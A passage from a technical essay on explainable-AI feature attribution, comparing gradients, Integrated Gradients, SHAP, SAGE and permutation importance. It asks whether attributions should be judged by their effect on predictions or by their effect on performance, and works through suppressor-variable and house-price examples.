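| Gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient × input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |

Both versions use the same rule and make the same decisions, but the gradient is nearly perfect in the first and useless in the second. The second version's output is flat around every molecule that contains the group, so all the derivatives are zero. The first version has a milder problem when a molecule contains the group twice. Only the strongest match affects the output, so the atoms of the other copy get no score.

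Integrated Gradients can fail here too. Matuszek and colleagues added layers to one network that pass redundant information between neighbouring atoms without changing any decision. The average AUROC fell only to 0.97, but the share of molecules with a perfect ranking fell from 100% to 7.6%. Atoms outside the group had briefly influenced the output along the path from the baseline to the molecule.

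They warn against using WOMBAT as a leaderboard, since hand-built networks can show that a failure is possible but not how often it occurs in trained ones. The hand-built networks also never make mistakes, so the atoms that determine the prediction are always the ones that make it correct. A benchmark of this kind therefore can't separate a feature's effect on predictions from its effect on performance.

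### Replacing words instead of deleting them

Removing features can also make text inputs unfamiliar, because deleting a sentence's most important words often leaves it ungrammatical. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how often altered text was unfamiliar in the study that used a second model to rewrite the top-scoring words. They used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model, one trained further on the task and one trained to follow general instructions. They called an altered film review unfamiliar if the language model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99% of the original reviews.

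When words were chosen by the length of the gradient, deleting them made 20% of the reviews unfamiliar to the instruction-following version, and replacing them with a placeholder for an unknown word made 97.5% unfamiliar. Rewriting made between 1.4% and 8.3% unfamiliar, depending on the rewriting model. None of these changes had much effect on the version trained on the task. For the instruction-following version, the three rewriting models largely agreed on which attribution methods were best, but deletion and placeholders gave different rankings.

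The gradient's length did well when the model had been trained on the task. On a second set of film reviews, changing the prediction required rewriting an average of 29.1% of the words, against 43.8% for random scores and 43.3% for Integrated Gradients. For the instruction-following model the advantage nearly disappeared (42.1% against 45.4% for random scores), and on news articles no method consistently beat random scores. These averages somewhat understate the differences because the procedure stopped once it had masked half the text. Rewriting also differs from deletion because it replaces a word with one that makes another answer more likely, and a word can matter under one test but not the other.

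## Should gradient attributions be judged by effect or by performance?

A removal test can favour one set of scores if the evaluator records the trained model's predictions and another if the evaluator retrains the model and measures accuracy. The choice between these tests depends mostly on what the explanation is for. But choosing performance doesn't always determine which scores are better, because a feature can be essential to a model's accuracy without containing any information about the target.

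### The case for effect

Effect is easier to measure than performance. The owner of the house-price model can compute the gradient of a prediction on the day a house goes on the market, but can compute the gradient of the loss only after the house sells. *Feature Importance*, a chapter from an older edition of Molnar's textbook, lists the need for true outcomes as a disadvantage of permutation importance.

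The chapter also considers people worried about tampering, who need to know how far a manipulated feature can move the output, not how much accuracy it provides. In the model with the column of random numbers, a seller who could edit that column could raise the predicted price by $40,000 for each unit they changed it, even though the column's permutation importance is zero.

The best argument for judging attributions by effect is that they can then explain wrong predictions. Suppose a house has the value 2.5 in a column of random numbers, and the model overprices the house by $100,000 entirely because of that column. A list of the features that make the model more accurate would leave out the random column, even though it caused the error.

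A defender of performance can reply that the problem is averaging over many houses. If we know this house's sale price, we can calculate that setting the random column to its average lowers the squared error by 10,000 (with prices in thousands of dollars). This identifies the cause and also shows that it did harm, which a measure of effect can't do. This is a good reply, but it works only once the sale price is known.

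Effect scores also include a model's responses to noise. This isn't a defect, because the model's owner should want to know about those responses.

### The case for performance

However, people often read more into the scores. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) argue in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that people who hear that a feature is important tend to assume it is statistically associated with the target. They worry, for example, that a pathologist with a saliency map of a tissue sample will look for familiar patterns in it and ignore unfamiliar ones, so that a misleading map reinforces a false belief.

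Some applied researchers now warn that a feature can have a large gradient without being relevant to accuracy. *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026), which uses neural networks in pure mathematics, gives this warning. But it then blurs the distinction by listing SHAP with permutation importance as a measure of predictive performance, which SHAP usually isn't.

In an extreme example of overfitting from *Feature Importance*, Molnar trained a support vector machine on 200 examples with 50 random features and a random target, so there was nothing to learn. The model's average absolute error was 0.29 on the training data and 0.82 on new data, where always predicting zero would have given 0.78. He then shuffled each feature and divided the error after shuffling by the error before. X42 had the highest ratio on the training data, 1.21, but its ratio on the new data was only 1.04.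 A plot of the average prediction against X42 showed that the model did respond to it.

Molnar makes a case for both training and test data, and admits that he has no definite answer. Measurements on training data show how much the model relies on a feature, while those on test data show how much the feature contributes to accuracy on unseen examples. One practical argument against test data is that people like to train their final model on all their data, which leaves no unseen examples. Cross-validation avoids this problem, but the models it tests differ slightly from the final one.

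The choice is easier because reliance can be measured more directly than through training error. One can shuffle X42 and record how far the predictions move, on either dataset and without labels. The error on new data can then be used to measure performance alone. The ratios also exaggerate the difference between the two results. Error rises by about 0.06 on the training data and 0.03 on the new data, and the second rise is presumably due to chance, since shuffling a feature unrelated to the target shouldn't change the expected error.

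A prediction gradient would correctly show how this model's predictions respond to X42. But a scientist who concluded from this that X42 helps predict the target would be investigating noise.

### What can happen in a fixed model

A feature can affect a model's performance only if changing it changes the model's predictions, because the loss depends only on the prediction and the true answer. But a feature can change predictions without improving them. The table gives the possible cases for house-price models with standardised, unrelated columns, tested on new houses.

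| Feature | Changes the prediction? | Change in squared error after shuffling | Change in squared error after setting to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Yes | +7,200 | +3,600 |
| Random numbers | Yes | 0 | −1,600 |
| Age, in a model that adds 20 per unit instead of subtracting 20 | Yes | −800 | −1,200 |
| The buyer's shoe size, which the model ignores | No | 0 | 0 |

In any row where the prediction doesn't change, the error doesn't change either. So if a feature has no measured effect on a model's predictions, there is no need to test its effect on that model's performance.

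But the screen has to cover every value of the feature that matters. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates three claims about a feature: that the model doesn't depend on it anywhere, that the model doesn't depend on it near a given input, and that the derivative at that input is zero. Each claim implies the next but isn't implied by it. A zero gradient establishes only the third, and in a saturated model a feature with a zero gradient can still have a large effect on both predictions and accuracy.

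The asymmetry is also specific to one trained model. If the model had never used age, age would have no effect on its predictions, yet a better model could use age to lower the squared error by 400. Raskutti and colleagues call this possible reduction risk-based relevance, which compares the lowest loss achievable with and without a feature.

They also work out when these notions of irrelevance coincide. Suppose the target is an exact function of the features, and no feature is determined by the others. Then, under some conditions on smoothness and on the range of the data, the derivative with respect to a feature is zero throughout the data exactly when that feature adds no information about the target beyond what the other features provide. House prices meet neither main assumption, because identical houses sell for different amounts and a table of real houses usually contains columns that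 repeat one another.

### Suppressor variables

Suppose that a microphone records a signal y, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, plus some hum e. A second microphone picks up only the hum. Let e be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and unrelated to y. The features are

x₁ = y + e, x₂ = e

and the model f = x₁ − x₂ is always exactly right. Its gradient is (1, −1).

The second recording, x₂, is a suppressor variable, like the third feature in the earlier variant of the retraining benchmark's artificial data. It is useless by itself for predicting y, since the chance that y is 1 is 50% whatever the value of x₂. But shuffling x₂ turns the prediction into y + e − e′, where e′ is hum from another recording. The sign of the prediction is then right only 76% of the time, and this would fall to 59% if the hum were three times as loud. A model retrained without x₂ would also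 do worse, because the best possible guess from x₁ alone is right only 84% of the time.

The integrated loss gradient nonetheless gives x₂ no credit. In the earlier formula for a linear model, each feature's score is its part of the prediction times [(y − b) + (y − f)]. With a baseline of zero for both features, the baseline prediction b is 0. The model is always right, so y − f is 0 and the bracket is just y. The scores are

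φ₁ = (y + e) × y = 1 + ey
φ₂ = −e × y = −ey

Since e is unrelated to y, the averages are 1 and 0. All of the explained fit goes to x₁. (This is a calculation from Hentschel's published formula.)

| Question | Measure | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the prediction respond to it? | Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Does this model's accuracy depend on it? | Rise in squared error after shuffling | 4 | 2 |
| Would a new model miss it? | Best accuracy without it | 50% | 84% |
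| How much of the explained fit does it get? | Average integrated loss gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Is it informative by itself? | Best accuracy from it alone | 84% | 50% |

x₂ affects the model's error even though its attribution is zero. SAGE also gives 1 and 0 when it draws missing values from their overall distribution, and its calculation shows where the zero comes from. If x₂ enters the model first, it adds hum to a prediction that had none and raises the squared error by 1. If it enters second, it removes the hum that x₁ added and lowers the squared error by 1, so its average contribution is zero. If SAGE instead fills in values that are plausible given the known feature, x₂ no longer raises the error when it enters first, and it gets about 0.22 of the credit.

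So "performance" covers at least two things: how much accuracy depends on having a feature, and how much the feature reveals about the target by itself. For the hum (x₂), the first is large and the second is zero. In Raskutti and colleagues' terms, x₂ is relevant functionally, conditionally (given x₁) and by risk. It is irrelevant marginally, meaning by itself, and causally, because playing a different hum wouldn't change the signal.

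### Must an important feature be associated with the target?

Wilming and colleagues analyse a more general version of this problem, in which both features contain partly correlated noise. They derive the scores that popular methods give when applied to the best possible classifier, which is linear. Prediction gradients, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance, LIME and both main versions of SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score. So does pixel removal, which researchers often use to test the other methods.

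The methods that gave the suppressor a score of zero all use the correlations in the data. Pattern scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output, which in the microphone example is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The M-plot shows the average prediction among examples that share a value of the feature. For x₂ the plot is a flat line at zero, because at every level of hum half the signals are 1 and half are −1. A version of Shapley values that divides the squared correlation between prediction and target among the features also gave zero when it used the same trained model for every subset of features, but gave a nonzero score when it used a new model for each subset.

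Wilming and colleagues add that taking only the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, since the suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative feature's. That is true, but in their two-feature example the ratio depends on the features' units. When both features have a standard deviation of 1, the suppressor's weight is always smaller.

Building on these results, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that all attribution methods should have the "statistical association property", meaning that any feature given a significant nonzero score must be associated with the target. They regard this property as necessary, though not sufficient, for diagnosing models and data, making scientific discoveries, and choosing what to intervene on.

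Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure tends to change with age, so a good model uses age to work out whether a patient's reading is unusual. A high score for age could wrongly convince a doctor that the model is faulty, or a researcher that age is linked to the disease. They conclude that one can't interpret even a simple linear model without knowing how its features are related. The same weights would mean something quite different if x₁ and x₂ were independent sources of information.

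They extend the criticism to ROAR, ROAD and other removal tests. Removing x₂ from the microphone model lowers its accuracy, so a method that ranks x₂ highly passes the test. Such a test therefore can't settle the question for anyone who thinks x₂ shouldn't count as important.

They recommend benchmarks with artificial data instead, where researchers know which features are associated with the target. Existing benchmarks include image classification tasks, brain scans with artificial lesions, and texts with a balanced mix of genders. An earlier image benchmark with 64 features confirmed that most methods highlight suppressors. According to Haufe and colleagues, another controlled study found that methods assigned more importance to visually striking parts of an image, regardless of whether those parts were informative, a nuisance, or absent from the training data.

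The case is strong for scientific discovery, at least when the goal is to find which single features are linked to the target, but it is weaker for diagnosis. If the second microphone breaks and records only silence, the model's accuracy falls from 100% to 84%. An engineer who wants to anticipate this needs a method that gives the suppressor a high score, but Pattern gives it zero.

Interactions are another difficulty. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent coin tosses, recorded as 1 or −1, and let the target be their product. Neither toss alone is informative about the product, so a method that satisfies the property must give both a score of zero, even though together they determine the target. Raskutti and colleagues use an equivalent example to separate marginal from conditional relevance. Haufe and colleagues mention a complex interaction of unknown genetic factors as an example of what researchers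 hope to discover with these methods. If no gene were informative alone, as with the coin tosses, a method that scores single genes and satisfies their property could not find the interaction. Wilming and colleagues had acknowledged in 2023 that their definition covers one feature at a time, and had left interactions to future work.

Haufe and colleagues also accept that what counts as a correct explanation depends on the user. A developer who wants to delete unused columns, for example, needs to know which features the model uses, including suppressors. Haufe and colleagues' demand is therefore best read as applying only to certain conclusions. A gradient is good evidence that a particular model responds to age, but no evidence that age is linked to a disease.

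### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers who use Shapley values had a related argument. SHAP and SAGE both require a choice about how to fill in missing features. The observational approach uses values that are plausible given the known features, and the interventional approach draws values from the missing features' overall distribution.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that only the interventional approach is right. They take the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where both features are 0 or 1 and are always equal. When both features are 1, the observational approach splits the credit, as with the duplicated area column, and gives each a score of 0.25, although the model doesn't use x₂. The interventional approach gives x₂ a score of 0.

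Janzing and colleagues argue that the numbers entered into a model cause its output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. They therefore distinguish the real features of an object from the inputs to the algorithm. In the microphone example, louder hum raises x₁ and x₂ together and leaves the prediction unchanged, but increasing only the number entered for x₂ lowers it. The gradient of −1 describes the effect of changing x₂ alone, which is what someone who can edit the inputs needs to know, but it would mislead someone who can only change the hum.

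Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that interventional Shapley values are true to the model, observational Shapley values are true to the data, and which is better depends on the application.

For the first, they trained a model on loans from a peer-to-peer lender to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they set up to ten of the highest-ranked features to their averages, one by one, and recorded how the predicted risk changed. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk much more. This result was almost guaranteed, so the experiment is more an illustration than a test. The model's log-odds were linear in the features, so a feature's interventional score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log-odds change when the feature is set to its average. (This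 is also the feature's Integrated Gradients score with the average input as the baseline.) Lowering the predicted risk also doesn't necessarily make a borrower more likely to repay.

The second example uses the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depends on 40 of them. The model was a Lasso, a linear model that keeps few features and tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, which may not be the one that matters. Observational values spread the credit across the group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. Training an Elastic Net instead can also help, because it spreads its weights over correlated genes, so interventional values reflect the correlations better.

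The interventional ("true to the model") and observational ("true to the data") approaches both divide up a prediction, whether or not it is correct. Neither uses labels, so choosing between them isn't a choice between measuring effect and measuring performance. Wilming and colleagues showed that observational values, too, can give credit to suppressors. In a recording with y = 1 and e = −1, for example, x₁ is 0 and x₂ is −1. The interventional approach gives the whole prediction of 1 to x₂. The observational approach gives half to each feature, although x₂ is unrelated to the target. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two approaches as a source of controversy.

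### From the model to the world

In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) set out when a description of a model that predicts well is also a description of the world. They distinguish auditing a model from using it for scientific inference, and insist that the two "must not be conflated". An auditor is sceptical of the model and checks it against known facts or rules, whereas a scientist has to trust the model enough to learn from it, and should do so only after several rounds of auditing.

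Their procedure starts with a question about the data, such as how students' expected grades in mathematics vary with their grades in Portuguese. The question must be answerable from the best possible predictor and some knowledge of how the features are distributed. The researcher then takes a calculation that would give the right answer for the best predictor, applies it to the trained model, and estimates how far off the result may be. The error comes partly from the difference between the trained model and the best predictor, and partly from limited data.

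In one worked example, a neural network predicts mathematics grades in Portuguese schools with a mean squared error of 8.9 on test data, compared with 16.0 for a straight line based on the Portuguese grade alone. An M-plot of the network shows the predicted mathematics grade rising with the Portuguese grade. This result is fairly certain for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 on the 20-point scale and very uncertain outside that range, where there are few students. The uncertainty intervals assume that the learning procedure finds the best predictor on average, which nobody can test. The plot shows only an association, so it doesn't show that teaching a student more Portuguese would improve her mathematics.

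Plain gradients don't meet Freiesleben and colleagues' condition that two models with nearly the same predictions get nearly the same answer. Without this condition, an accurate model could still give a badly wrong answer. For example, the earlier function x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂) has almost the same predictions as x₁ alone but different derivatives. A network's gradient may therefore be far from that of the best predictor, however accurate the network is. SmoothGrad reduces this problem as long as the noisy inputs resemble real data.

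### Which standard for which task?

Effect is the natural starting point for auditing, because an audit examines the model, including its behaviour on unusual inputs. But the auditor first has to decide what counts as a violation. Raskutti and colleagues show that common definitions of fairness correspond to different kinds of irrelevance. The derivative of the prediction with respect to a protected attribute such as sex fits the idea that similar people should get similar predictions. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute. Equalized odds requires this independence among people with the same true outcome, so checking it requires labels.

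A gradient can mislead about demographic parity in either direction. If a hiring model doesn't take an applicant's sex as an input, the derivative with respect to sex is zero, but the model may use other columns correlated with it. Conversely, suppose x₁ is a test score distorted by the applicant's sex and x₂ records the distortion, as in the microphone example. The derivative with respect to x₂ is −1, yet the predictions are unrelated to sex because the model subtracts the distortion, and deleting x₂ would bring the bias back. Observational Shapley values help with the first problem. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality without body mass index, and that feature still received credit in the observational values because it is correlated with features the model did use.

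Explaining an error requires looking at both effect and performance on the individual example. Contributions to the prediction show which features moved it, and the true label shows whether each one moved it towards the answer or away from it. For the house with a random number of 2.5, we can compare the squared error with and without the random column. A dataset average of either effect or performance can't replace this comparison.

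Features should be selected by the model's performance on unseen data after retraining. Scores based on association would discard the second microphone, and scores based on effect would keep the column of random numbers. Since redundant columns can replace one another, one should delete columns one at a time and retest after each deletion. Effect is enough only when the sole aim is to slim down an existing model, because a column that never changes the model's predictions can be removed without retraining.

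Someone who wants to learn about the data should first decide which kind of relevance matters, then choose a method. M-plots and Pattern suit questions about what information a feature provides by itself, and retraining suits questions about what it adds to the other features. Causal claims need an experiment or further assumptions. Raskutti and colleagues prove that, under randomisation, a feature has no causal effect on the outcome exactly when it has no statistical association with it. Gradients may help researchers choose which genes to test in such an experiment, but some of those genes will be suppressors or reflect chance patterns.
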